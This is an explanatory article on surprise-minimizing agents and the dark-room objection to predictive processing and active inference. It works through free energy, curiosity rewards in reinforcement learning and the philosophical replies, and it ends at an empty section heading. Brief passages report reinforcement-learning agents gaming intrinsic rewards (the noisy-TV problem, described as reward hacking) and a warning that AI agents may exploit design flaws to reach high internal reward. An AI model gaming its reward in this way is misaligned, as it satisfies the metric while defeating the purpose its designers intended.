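# Surprise-Minimizing Agents and the Dark-Room Problem

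## Surprise, prediction error and free energy

A surprise-minimizing agent is an organism or artificial system that acts to keep its observations probable under a model of what it normally observes. In neuroscience, the idea belongs to predictive processing, a family of theories which hold that the brain's main task is to reduce errors in predicting its own sensory input. In machine learning, it is a training method in which engineers reward a program only for reaching familiar situations and observe how it behaves. The dark-room problem is an objection that applies in both fields. An agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should, it seems, find the most predictable place within reach and stay there. The strength of the objection depends on what "surprise" means, and its technical sense differs from the everyday one.

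### Surprise and entropy

The surprise (or surprisal) of an observation o under a model m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it:

surprise = −ln p(o | m)

If the model treats an observation as certain, the probability is 1 and the surprise is 0. As the probability falls towards zero, the surprise grows without limit. Take a model of the weather in a desert town that gives a dry day a probability of 0.99 and a rainy day 0.01. A dry day then has a surprise of −ln 0.99, about 0.01, and a rainy day −ln 0.01, about 4.6. (The unit is the nat. For continuous quantities p is a density, which can exceed 1, so surprise can drop below zero.)

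Surprise here is a technical quantity, not an emotion. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer the word "surprisal" because "surprise" has caused so much confusion. Improbable events usually startle people, but felt surprise and technical surprise can differ. Thornton, Friston and Clark, in a 2012 dialogue, give the example of someone who perceives a pink elephant in the middle of the room. "Pink elephant" may well be the interpretation that minimizes technical surprise about the sensory data over the long run, yet the person is still astonished.

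Entropy is average surprise, with each observation weighted by how often it occurs. If it really does rain on one day in a hundred, the entropy of the desert weather is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.06. For a fair coin it is 0.69. The more evenly a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes, the higher its entropy. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) use this link in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* to connect biology to surprise. A living thing has to stay within a narrow range of states (a fish has to stay in water), so the distribution of its states must have low entropy. If the share of time one animal spends with each sensory signal matches the long-run distribution, low entropy is the same as low average surprise over time.

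Surprise depends on a model. A visitor to the desert town whose model gives rain and sun equal probability has an average surprise of 0.69, more than ten times the resident's, even though the weather is the same for both. If the resident moves to a town where it rains every other day but keeps the same model, the resident's average surprise rises to 2.3. *A Measure of Information Available for Inference* states the general rule: average surprise under a model is never lower than the entropy of the input, and the two are equal only when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. The variability of an input and its average surprise to a particular agent are therefore separate quantities. Thornton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a spectator who arrives for a football match and finds the players all running around the edge of the pitch. This is very improbable for football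 but quite ordinary for an athletics meeting, though the light reaching the spectator's eyes is the same.

### Why free energy is an upper bound on surprise

p(o | m) is harder to obtain for a real organism than in the weather example. An organism's generative model specifies how probable each hidden state s of the world is beforehand, p(s), and how probable each observation is given that state, p(o | s). To get the overall probability of an observation, the organism would have to sum p(o | s)p(s) over every possible hidden state, and the number of states grows very quickly as the world gets more complicated. Friston and colleagues conclude that agents cannot compute their own surprise and must work with a substitute, variational free energy.

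The substitute uses a second distribution, q(s), which stands for the agent's current belief about the hidden states. Its definition is

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s | m) ]

where the sum runs over hidden states. The agent has everything in this formula already: its belief and its generative model. Now split the joint probability with the product rule, p(o, s | m) = p(s | o, m) p(o | m), and the free energy becomes

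F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s | o, m) ] − ln p(o | m)

The last term is the surprise. The sum in front of it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise, and the two are equal exactly when the belief is the posterior.

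Suppose an agent's model gives a probability of 0.8 to a lamp being on. The room looks bright with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. The agent sees a dark room. The model's total probability for that observation is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26 = 1.35. If the agent leaves its belief at 0.8, its free energy is 1.86. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers the belief that the lamp is on to 0.31 and free energy to 1.35. Changing the belief further cannot reduce free energy, because the surprise of the observation is its lower bound. The agent can still act to change what it observes next. If it presses the switch and the room looks bright, the surprise is only 0.30.

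*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that minimizing free energy in general only lowers an upper bound on surprise, although writers on the subject often say that it minimizes surprise itself. The lamp example supports this, since the surprise stayed at 1.35 while the agent revised its belief.

### From free energy to prediction error

Much of the debate about dark rooms is in terms of prediction error, with no mention of free energy. The two coincide, near enough, when the distributions in the model are Gaussian (bell curves). The negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is the squared distance from the mean, divided by twice the variance, plus a term for the variance itself. Improbability turns into squared error. If the agent's belief is also a narrow Gaussian, so that a single best guess v can stand in for it, then free energy is, up to a constant,

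F ≈ ½ [ Πₒ (o − g(v))² + Πₚ (v − vₚ)² − ln Πₒ − ln Πₚ ]

Here g(v) is the observation the model predicts if the hidden state is v, and vₚ is the value the agent expected beforehand. Πₒ is the precision, or inverse variance, of the senses, and Πₚ is the precision of the prior expectation. Buckley and colleagues derive this form using variances instead of precisions. Without the logarithms at the end, an agent could get rid of any error by treating all its signals as noise.

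Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, gives the example of an animal inferring the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The expected light intensity is the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3, its eye registers a light intensity of 2, and both variances are 1. A guess of 3 predicts a light intensity of 9, and the error terms total 24.5. A smaller guess reduces the sensory error but departs further from the prior expectation. The best compromise is a size of about 1.6, where the error terms total roughly 1.1. This compromise depends on the relative precision of the prior expectation and the sensory signal. If the prior expectation were a hundred times as precise, the guess would settle near 2.7 and most of the sensory error would remain.

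In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) base the dark-room objection on this simplified picture, in which an agent only minimizes a weighted sum of prediction errors and an absence of stimuli is the easiest thing to predict.

### Changing the belief or changing the input

Three terms run together in this literature. Predictive processing is a claim about brains: they compare incoming signals with predictions from an internal model and use the mismatch to correct the model. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed, is wider. It holds that living systems in general act as if minimizing variational free energy, and Friston presents it as a characterization of the systems that exist and not as a mechanism. Active inference is the account of action that goes with the principle, on which agents move in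 order to make their predictions come true. (For ranking whole plans it has a further score, expected free energy, which also counts the information that a plan should bring.)

According to *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots* (2019), an agent can respond to a prediction error by changing its belief or by acting on the world. An animal that expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that it is cold, or it can walk into the sun. Which it does depends on how firmly it holds the expectation. If no evidence can shift an expectation about observations, only action can remove the error, so the expectation works as a goal. Such an expectation is usually called a prior preference.

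Friston and colleagues built a simulated agent that expected, under its generative model, to travel along a Lorenz attractor, a path that loops endlessly around two centers without ever repeating. Its environment had no such attractor, and without action the agent's state would decay to a resting point. The expectation had very high precision, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. When the researchers let the agent act, it traced the looping path and held to it even when an outside force pushed it away. It only jittered around the resting point when they switched action off. The simulation included no reward. The researchers wrote the expectation in by hand, so the result shows that an expectation can serve as a goal but doesn't explain where an animal's expectations come from.

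### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

The artificial agents discussed here mostly come from reinforcement learning, where a reward defines the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the field as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences. The state is the agent's situation, such as the arrangement of blocks on a Tetris board, and an action is one move. The policy, nowadays usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and the environment passes to its next state. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A good policy may therefore accept a bad step now for the sake of better ones later. In reinforcement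 learning the agent can often see the state directly, whereas in active inference "state" normally means a hidden cause of the observations.

An extrinsic reward measures success at a task, like the score in a video game. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience. Engineers can use the intrinsic reward alone or add it to the extrinsic one, as total = extrinsic + β × intrinsic, where β sets the balance. For decades the standard intrinsic reward has been curiosity, which rewards the agent for being surprised. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward −ln p(next observation | current observation, action), computed on a compressed version of the image. This is surprise as defined above, and with a fixed-variance Gaussian it reduces to squared prediction error. They trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments.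 With one way of compressing the image, the curious agents collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent discovered 11 levels in Super Mario Bros., though none of the agents were rewarded for their score. Curiosity worked partly because of how people design games. Dying sends the player back to the beginning, where a curious agent gets little reward because it already knows that part well.

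The same researchers then set out to make their method fail. Even a perfect model cannot predict a truly random event, so the expected reward for watching one stays equal to the event's entropy indefinitely. They put a television into a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although some did reach it consistently after long training. This is called the noisy-TV problem, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats it as reward hacking, in which the policy collects the reward without gaining the useful information the reward was meant to represent.

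A noisy television can strongly attract an agent that seeks entropy. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations and can divide its time freely among states. They prove that the time it spends in each state is proportional to e^h, where h is the entropy of its observations there. The agent would spend about 148 times as long in a state with 5 nats of noise as in a state with none.

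An obvious fix is to reward improvement in prediction, since an agent can't get better at predicting static, but improvement is hard to measure. In tests reported in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a reward for raw prediction error failed completely when some cells of the environment were random. A reward for the drop in error after each single update still left the agent's model with a larger final error than random exploration did (2.94 against 2.35). *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) shows why comparing single errors is unreliable: the difference can be negative even when the agent has learned something. The paper's method instead compares the current error with an estimate of the error expected before the update. It did better in noisy mazes and Atari games, but the paper still describes robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

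Reversing the sign of a reward for surprise gives an agent a reason to avoid surprise. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, train one agent on the reward −ln p(state), which favours unfamiliar states, and another on ln p(state), which favours familiar ones. Both rewards use a running estimate of how probable each state is, given the states the agent has visited so far. The curiosity reward of Burda and colleagues is a looser opposite of ln p(state), because it scores a transition rather than a state. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed the reward for familiar states and described how each kind of agent can get by without learning anything. A novelty seeker can simply watch a world that changes by itself, and a surprise avoider may find a trivial solution in a world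 where nothing happens unless the agent acts. Hugessen and colleagues observed both problems. On a map full of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to catch them, which leaves fewer things moving about, while the surprise-seeking agent caught none. In a static maze, the surprise-seeking agent found its way to the goal, while the surprise-avoiding agent learned to stand still.

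## Why an agent that avoids surprise might choose a dark room

A surprise-avoiding agent learned to stand still in a static maze, which is how critics of predictive processing say a consistent surprise minimizer should behave. People don't behave like that, so either the theory must be flawed or the critics must misunderstand it.

### The argument in steps

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, reconstructs the basic reasoning. If all action serves to minimize surprise, and every stimulus is at least slightly surprising, an ideal agent should look for a place without stimuli. Such a place has no food and no mates, so a creature that settled there would die without offspring. Something other than surprise minimization must therefore drive action. This version takes for granted that the agent can find such a place and that leaving it would not pay off later. With those assumptions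 written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Everything the agent does serves to reduce its surprise.
2. The less an input varies, the less it surprises the agent, whatever the agent's own expectations are.
3. The agent can reach a place, such as a dark and silent room, where its input will stay the same for as long as it remains.
4. Time spent elsewhere would not reduce later surprise by enough to make up for the surprise it brings.

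Conclusion: the agent will go to the dark room and stay there.

People and most other animals don't seek out dark rooms and stay in them, so at least one premise is false for them. Critics reject premise 1. Anyone who wants to explain all behavior as minimizing surprise has to keep that premise and reject another.

Friston rejects premise 2, arguing that surprise depends on the agent's model, so a creature that expects light and company will find a dark room surprising. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), defend the same reply with what they call optimistic predictions, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar that persists through a famine. High precision is meant to explain why the agent acts on such an expectation instead of dropping it. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), reject premise 4 because an agent may do well to accept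 more surprise now if what it learns will reduce surprise later. Premise 3 fails wherever the surroundings become disordered unless the agent acts, as in some reinforcement learning experiments. People who answer that the agent would get hungry are also denying premise 3, since the body's signals change even if the room doesn't.

A few theorists give up premise 1 and allow the brain other drives, such as a habit of taking the nearest reward. Sims doubts that many will follow them, because predictive processing is attractive for explaining both perception and action with one principle. Allowing other drives also does not always abandon the premise. In the philosopher Andy Clark's version, a higher-level predictive model determines when habit should take over, and Sims points out that surprise minimization then controls everything again.

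### A robot, a room and a garden

Suppose a robot can stay in a room that always looks dark or go out into a garden. In the garden it sees a pond, a hedge, a cat or a blackbird, each a quarter of the time and in random order. Its model gives each sight a probability equal to its frequency in that place. Surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. The sight of the dark room therefore has a surprise of −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and each garden sight has a surprise of −log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the garden, its average surprise is 2f bits. This is lowest when f = 0, so a robot that minimizes its average surprise stays in the dark room.

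Learning more about the garden would not reduce the robot's surprise, because its model already matches the real frequencies and 2 bits is the entropy of the garden itself. The surprise comes from the garden's randomness rather than its light. If the four sights appeared in a fixed order, a robot that had learned the order could predict each one, and the garden would give it 0 bits of surprise, the same as the dark room. A bright room with a ticking clock would also be as good as a dark and silent one. But the robot would still have no reason to go out if the garden were only as good as the dark room, and it would face some surprise while it learned the order.

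Even a robot that grew up in the garden will move into the dark room if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose it keeps a single running tally for both places, and its first 100 observations were 96 garden sights, 24 of each of the four kinds, and 4 of darkness. Darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 bits and a garden sight only 2.1, so a robot that looks one step ahead stays in the garden. But every moment in the dark adds to the tally and makes darkness less surprising. After 20 more dark observations, darkness is as familiar as any of the four sights. Over the next 100 steps, the robot's total surprise would be about 177 bits if it moved into the room and about 204 if it stayed outside. To keep it in the garden, its model would need some expectation that more time in the dark would not weaken.

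### How the objection took shape

The idea is older than the dark-room debate. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces it to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared the cortex's goal of perfect prediction to Nirvana, in which "new stimuli cause the merest ripple in your consciousness". Mumford did not see this as an objection. Sims goes back further, to Freud, who in 1895 adopted the idea that the mind works to minimize a quantity (roughly, excitation) and had to add a "reality principle" to deal with very similar difficulties.

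The exchange with Friston began with Thornton's short comment *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010). Thornton asked what determines the range of causes that an agent's model can represent, since any sensory data fit several interpretations. Friston had suggested that systems do better when their internal structure matches the structure of the environment. Thornton thought this looked circular, because an agent can form a matching structure only if it already has one. He also asked what free energy adds to an explanation if surprise already explains the behavior. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010), Friston answered that prior expectations resolve the ambiguity, and that natural selection can shape the form of the model over generations. The advantage of free energy over surprise, he wrote, is that an agent can compute it. Neither paper mentions a dark room,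 but both address where an agent's model comes from, which became the central question in the later debate.

In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss the dark room as an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston thought the dialogue solved the problem. A year later Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, called the problem a mere misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. Klein disagreed, arguing that the problem is serious because the solutions available to predictive theories of the brain either fail to fit the evidence or require an unmanageable amount of computation. In 2020 Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, brought the objection to a wider audience of cognitive scientists, and Friston, Clark and Seth were among those who replied. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference.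 The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes a recent restatement of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and gives Friston's answer, that surprise is always relative to a model.

### Thornton's dilemma

In the dialogue, Thornton presents the difficulty as a choice between two unattractive readings of the theory. On the first, an agent may hold any model. The dark room is then no problem, because one can always credit the agent with a model on which leaving is less surprising than staying. But one can explain anything else the agent does in the same way, including staying, so "agents reduce surprise" becomes true by definition. On the second reading, the agent has no interpretation of its input, only the frequencies of raw sensory data. The theory then makes the definite but absurd prediction that the agent should block out its senses or, like the robot,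 move to the least stimulating place and never leave.

Thornton and colleagues illustrate the first reading with four camera robots in a football stadium. All four minimize surprise, and all receive an image with a pink blob in the top right corner. They differ only in how they assign probabilities:

- The first robot bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It finds pink mildly surprising, moves about to get a sharper view of the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier.
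- The second goes by the statistics of the image. Blobs are normal in images, so it does nothing.
- The third compares neighboring pixels and finds an area of plain color improbable. It wanders around the stadium until it comes upon a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth knows about football and the world in general. It recognizes a pink elephant standing on the pitch, and flees.

From the instruction to reduce surprise, nobody could have predicted any of this without also knowing the probabilities.

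Clark responds that natural selection would soon restrict the choice. Robots with a useless measure of surprise would not last, so the survivors' measures would suit their way of life. Friston goes further and claims that for any given environment a single model has the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that many kinds of animal share a wood, each adapted in its own way, and that ranking them requires assuming a niche and a period over which to average. Clark's argument seems stronger. Selection is a good reason to think that an animal's expectations are not arbitrary, but a biologist still has to find out what they are to predict what the animal will do.

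Sun and Firestone illustrate the dilemma with a dispute between B. F. Skinner and Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all human behavior. Chomsky replied that people do many things without reward, such as talking to themselves when alone or, in the case of children, imitating the noise of cars and airplanes. Skinner said that these activities reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this is either false or so flexible that it would fit any behavior. Sun and Firestone suspect that "we leave because we predict that we don't linger in dark rooms" has the same defect. The same reasoning could explain why people dance (they predict that they won't stay still) or give to charity. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that everyday psychological explanations, such as "we give because we want to be charitable", are just as circular. They may be right, but everyday psychology isn't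 meant to derive all behavior from one principle.

### Why hunger does not answer the objection

The most natural reaction to the dark room is that anyone inside would soon get hungry and leave. Sun and Firestone agree that people would leave, but they ask why minimizing prediction error should make them do so. They quote Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (The Brains Blog, 2015) likewise includes a lack of food, along with darkness and silence, among the sad predictions that come true in a quiet corner.

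Suppose the robot's battery loses one percentage point an hour. A model that predicts a one-point drop each hour will be right every time, from 100 down to 0. The reading keeps changing but is never surprising, so the robot stays in the dark until it stops working. The hunger reply rests on confusing a changing signal with an unpredictable one. The argument still works if premises 2 and 3 refer to predictable input instead of unvarying input.

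Schwartenbeck and colleagues write that starvation in a dark room would be highly surprising. This appears to contradict Klein, but they have a different agent in mind, one with an inborn aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar. If the robot's model permanently expected a nearly full battery, each hour in the dark would surprise it more, and it would have a reason to look for a charger. Without that fixed expectation, a falling battery would not get the robot moving. The appeal to hunger therefore helps only someone who has already rejected premise 2 and can explain why the expectation stays fixed as evidence against it builds up. Ordinary psychology doesn't have this gap, because a person who foresees hunger also wants to avoid it. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, observes that the theory has a small toolkit, with "no desires, no drives, no reward signals".

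Natural selection is a good explanation of why no animals stay in the dark until they starve, since such animals would leave no descendants. But it does not by itself identify what makes the surviving animals leave the dark.

Bodily needs do not fully explain why a person would leave a dark room. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" that supplies the right nutrients by drip, keeps the temperature ideal and maintains every other bodily function. An agent that expected only a well-regulated body should be content to stay there indefinitely, but Sun and Firestone think a person would be unlikely to. This thought experiment rests on intuition, though the intuition is hard to resist. A defender of premise 1 therefore has to say that people also have expectations about friends, walks and much else, and each added expectation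 further exposes the theory to Thornton's charge that it can accommodate anything.

### Three separate concerns

Schwartenbeck and colleagues had already distinguished why surprise minimizers don't seek out an empty environment from why they actively explore. Sims adds the worry about triviality and treats the dark-room problem as three concerns. These are connected because a reply to one can make another worse.

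Sims's "negative problem" is to explain which conditions a creature will seek if its actions always reduce surprise, and why those aren't the conditions of a dark room. This requires an account of what the creature expects and how it came to expect it. Some expectations must be innate, because cave animals seek out darkness and other species avoid it, even though the regularities in an environment are there for every species to learn. The account must also cover why experience doesn't revise these innate expectations. Sims thinks this is difficult for anyone who confines predictive processing to the brain, because if the body's needs figure in the brain only as one more prediction, the brain should be able to correct that prediction like any other. A theorist who abandons premise 1 must instead explain what the other drives are and how they work together with prediction.

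Even if a theorist specifies the niche, the "positive problem" of explaining exploration, play and the seizing of opportunities remains. What is probable for an animal can differ from what is good for it, and Sims takes examples from the cognitive scientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. Should a wolf that meets a sudden abundance of deer eat only its usual amount? Should someone who has always been poor turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar? To solve this problem, a theorist would have to derive from surprise minimization when an agent will pursue something unfamiliar, without adding a separate taste for novelty. The derivation should also cover behavior that seems to bring no gain in prediction. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favorite song and a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip. Sims suggests that the lottery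 winner has a deeper expectation, of staying fed and acquiring resources, that outweighs a lifetime's familiarity with poverty. This gives the right result, but only by adding another expectation to the theory.

This raises the concern that the free energy principle lacks empirical content. Its defenders have pointed out that falsifiability is a poor test of a scientific explanation, and that natural selection can also look true by definition, although biologists rightly treat it as a causal process. Sims reports Klein's subtler complaint that a tautology may give us reason to believe that something is so but does not explain why it happens. Klein would class the principle with the frictionless plane, as an idealization that is literally false but perhaps still useful. Seth and colleagues accept that the principle is a framework rather than a testable hypothesis, and see its value in the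 testable models it generates.

To meet the concern about content, someone must specify the agent's model and the relevant time period before looking at its behavior, then derive a prediction that could prove false. Van de Cruys and colleagues say their theory allows this because, once an organism, its niche and its initial expectations are defined, everything else must follow from the attempt to minimize long-term prediction error. Sun and Firestone object that neither reply names a finding that should lower anyone's confidence in the theory. An animal's initial expectations are hard to establish independently of its behavior, but an engineer can write down an artificial agent's expectations before its first run. In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton expected working computer models to eventually replace the philosophical argument with empirical tests, and Friston agreed.

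## Built-in expectations that make darkness surprising

The robot that moved into the dark room had learned all its expectations from its surroundings, so darkness could become familiar to it with enough time. Friston's reply to the dark-room problem is that living things start out with expectations about the life they will lead. An animal's body and brain embody these expectations, and a dark room can violate them however little happens there.

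### The entropy of the input and surprise under a model

In the 2012 dialogue by Thornton and colleagues, Friston distinguishes two quantities. H(s) is the entropy of the sensory input, which depends only on how often each signal occurs. H(s | m) is the average surprise of that input to an agent with model m:

H(s | m) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s | m)

Here p(s) is the real frequency of a signal and p(s | m) is the probability that the agent's model gives to it. (In this notation s is a sensory signal, like o in the free-energy formulas, and not a hidden state.) The symbol can mislead, because in information theory H(s | m) usually stands for conditional entropy, which is never larger than H(s). Friston's quantity can be much larger, because it also includes the mismatch between the input and the model:

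H(s | m) = H(s) + Σ p(s) log₂ [ p(s) / p(s | m) ]

A dark room reduces H(s) to zero, but it reduces H(s | m) only for an agent whose model gives darkness a high probability. According to Friston, organisms minimize H(s | m), and the dark-room objection confuses this with minimizing H(s).

Suppose an engineer gives the robot a fixed expectation of 0.01 for darkness and 0.2475 for each of the four garden sights. Darkness now has a surprise of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, and each garden sight has a surprise of about 2.0 bits, so the robot leaves the room. A second robot, built for caves, has an expectation of 0.99 for darkness and 0.0025 for each garden sight. The table gives each robot's average surprise in each place, in bits.

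| Robot and place | Entropy of the input | Mismatch with the model | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden robot in the dark room | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Garden robot in the garden | 2 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| Cave robot in the dark room | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cave robot in the garden | 2 | 6.64 | 8.64 |

The two robots face the same input and make opposite choices. This is a counterexample to premise 2 of the original argument, that less varied input is always less surprising, whatever the agent expects. Friston's reply therefore succeeds as a rebuttal of that argument.

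The expectation doesn't have to be strong. If the four garden sights are equally probable, the robot prefers the garden whenever its probability for darkness is below 0.2. But the expectation does have to stay fixed. The robot with the running tally also began with a low probability for darkness, and it still did better by moving in, because each dark moment made the next one less surprising. With the fixed expectation, 100 steps in the dark cost 664 bits and 100 steps in the garden cost 201. (Why evidence doesn't wear the expectation down is a separate problem.)

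A fixed expectation can also give the robot a new place to stay indefinitely. Suppose its model gives the hedge a probability of 0.27, the other three garden sights 0.24 each and darkness 0.01. A lit room contains a picture of the hedge that the robot can't tell from the real one. The garden's four sights, seen in random order, have an average surprise of 2.02 bits. The picture always has a surprise of 1.89 bits, so the robot should keep looking at it. In general, an agent that only minimizes average surprise under fixed probabilities for single observations does best to find the most probable observation and stay with it.

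Friston answers in the dialogue that a model shaped by a changing world must itself include wandering from one sensory state to another. A robot that expected its view to keep changing would soon find an unchanging picture surprising, just as the simulated agent on the Lorenz attractor resisted coming to rest. The built-in expectations therefore have to cover whole sequences of observations, so an aversion to the dark is not enough.

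### Where the expectations come from

In Friston's account, these expectations arise over several timescales. Evolution gives a species its basic form, development and learning adjust the individual, and perception deals with the present moment. A spectator who arrives for football and sees people running around the pitch can reinterpret the event as athletics only because she has learned what athletics is. She could learn that only because evolution produced creatures that survive long enough to learn.

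These expectations can be built into the body rather than held as thoughts. Friston's example is the eye, whose receptors respond to certain wavelengths and so embody an assumption about the light an animal will meet. Sims adds that the mammalian eye responds to changing patterns of light, so a complete lack of visual stimulation might count as surprising. Other expectations concern the state of the body. On this view, the brain predicts signals about heart rate, blood sugar and temperature, and the animal feels a departure from the predicted range as hunger, thirst or cold. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, expectations can be learned as well as inherited. Repeating an action can turn it into a habit, and children adopt expectations from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily ones.

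Friston argues that a dark room has low surprise for an agent if and only if evolution or development has fitted the agent to live there. His best illustration is the troglophiles, animals adapted to life in caves, which are real dark-room agents. He concludes that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", and says the tautology is deliberate because natural selection involves the same one.

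Cave animals show that a lack of variety does not attract or repel animals in general. They don't show that expectations draw an animal to its habitat, since a biologist could describe the same facts by saying that cave animals like the dark. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) mentions, as uncertain, the hypothesis that humans evolved to leave dark rooms because doing so helped them survive. Even if this is true, evolution could have given them either an expectation or a desire.

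### Turning a reward into an expectation

In the mathematics, it is easy to exchange one for the other. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, start with a reward R(s) for each state s and define a preference distribution

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

where the sum runs over all states and β, a positive number, sets how strongly the agent favors rewarding states. Taking the negative logarithm gives

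−ln C(s) = −βR(s) + constant

The left side is the surprise of the state under C. The constant is the same for every state, so the states with the highest reward have the lowest surprise, and the policy with the highest average reward has the lowest average surprise.

The robot's expectations can be recovered from a reward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 3.21 for each of the four garden sights and 0 for darkness, with β = 1. The exponentials are about 24.75 for each garden sight and 1 for darkness, which add up to 100. Dividing by 100 gives 0.2475 and 0.01, the same probabilities as before. A robot that expects the garden will therefore make the same choice as one that gets a reward for seeing it. The conversion works for any finite reward on a finite set of states, including a reward for sitting in the dark.

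Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019), in *Active inference*, compared an active inference agent with a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent in a small simulated environment with a goal to reach and holes to avoid. When they converted the rewards into prior preferences, the two agents behaved almost identically. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, conclude more generally that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. They write that goal-directed behavior does not follow from minimizing free energy alone.

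There is one real difference from ordinary reward. Active inference agents normally choose plans by the divergence between the states they predict and the states they prefer. In a fully observed environment, Da Costa and colleagues show, this divergence is the expected surprise under C minus the entropy of the predicted states. The subtraction favors variety. For the robot with the picture of the hedge, the divergence is 1.89 bits in front of the picture and only 0.02 in the garden, so it goes outside. An ordinary reward maximizer with the equivalent reward would stay with the picture. The two kinds of agent come together when β grows without limit and only the best states matter, although even then the standard planning scheme guarantees the highest reward only one step ahead. (A recursive version extends the guarantee to any finite number of steps.)

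The entropy term changes behavior, but calling the reward an expectation does not. The garden robot prefers the garden because an engineer chose the number 0.01, and the explanation would be much the same if the engineer had chosen a reward. Badly chosen expectations also cause the same trouble as badly chosen rewards. *On the universal definition of intelligence* describes any state where an AI agent gets a high internal reward as that agent's own "dark room", and warns that agents may exploit weaknesses in the design to reach it.

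### Expecting the garden while sitting in the dark

Suppose someone locks the garden robot in the dark room. If the robot has only one set of probabilities, it has to keep assigning a 99% probability to seeing the garden, and it will keep being wrong. A robot with two sets could predict darkness correctly and still prefer the garden.

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) argue that the literature contains two designs and often fails to separate them. They call the design with a single set of expectations "optimistic" predictive processing, because its priors make the agent expect favorable outcomes. They call the other "preference" predictive processing and date it to a 2015 paper by Friston and others. This design stores what the agent has learned about the world in two tables, A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, C. In their example,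 an agent that prefers to see red explores a world where everything is blue. The agent learns to expect blue but still prefers red.

Table C guides action, and the agent doesn't revise it to fit the facts, so Junker and colleagues conclude that it functions as a desire. ("Humean", in their title, refers to the view associated with David Hume that action needs a desire as well as a belief.) Friston and others often describe preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. Junker and colleagues answer that any probability distribution counts as a "belief" in this mathematics, so the term doesn't specify whether the agent uses the distribution to describe the world or to change it.

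The claim that organisms minimize H(s | m) is now ambiguous, because m could be either of two distributions. The surprise of darkness is zero under the locked-up robot's forecasting model, which treats darkness as certain, and 6.6 bits under the preference distribution. Saying that darkness surprises this robot therefore only means that darkness is not what the robot wants.

A defender could still hope to derive the preferences from experience, which would make them more like ordinary beliefs. Junker and colleagues examine a 2021 method in which an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. They compare the agent to a visitor in an Italian village who picks dishes at random, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, decides it must be a favorite and eats it forever after. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to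 seek out obstacles. By the same rule, an agent that grew up in a dark room would learn to prefer dark rooms, so frequency alone can't explain why people avoid them.

### Whether selection can choose the model

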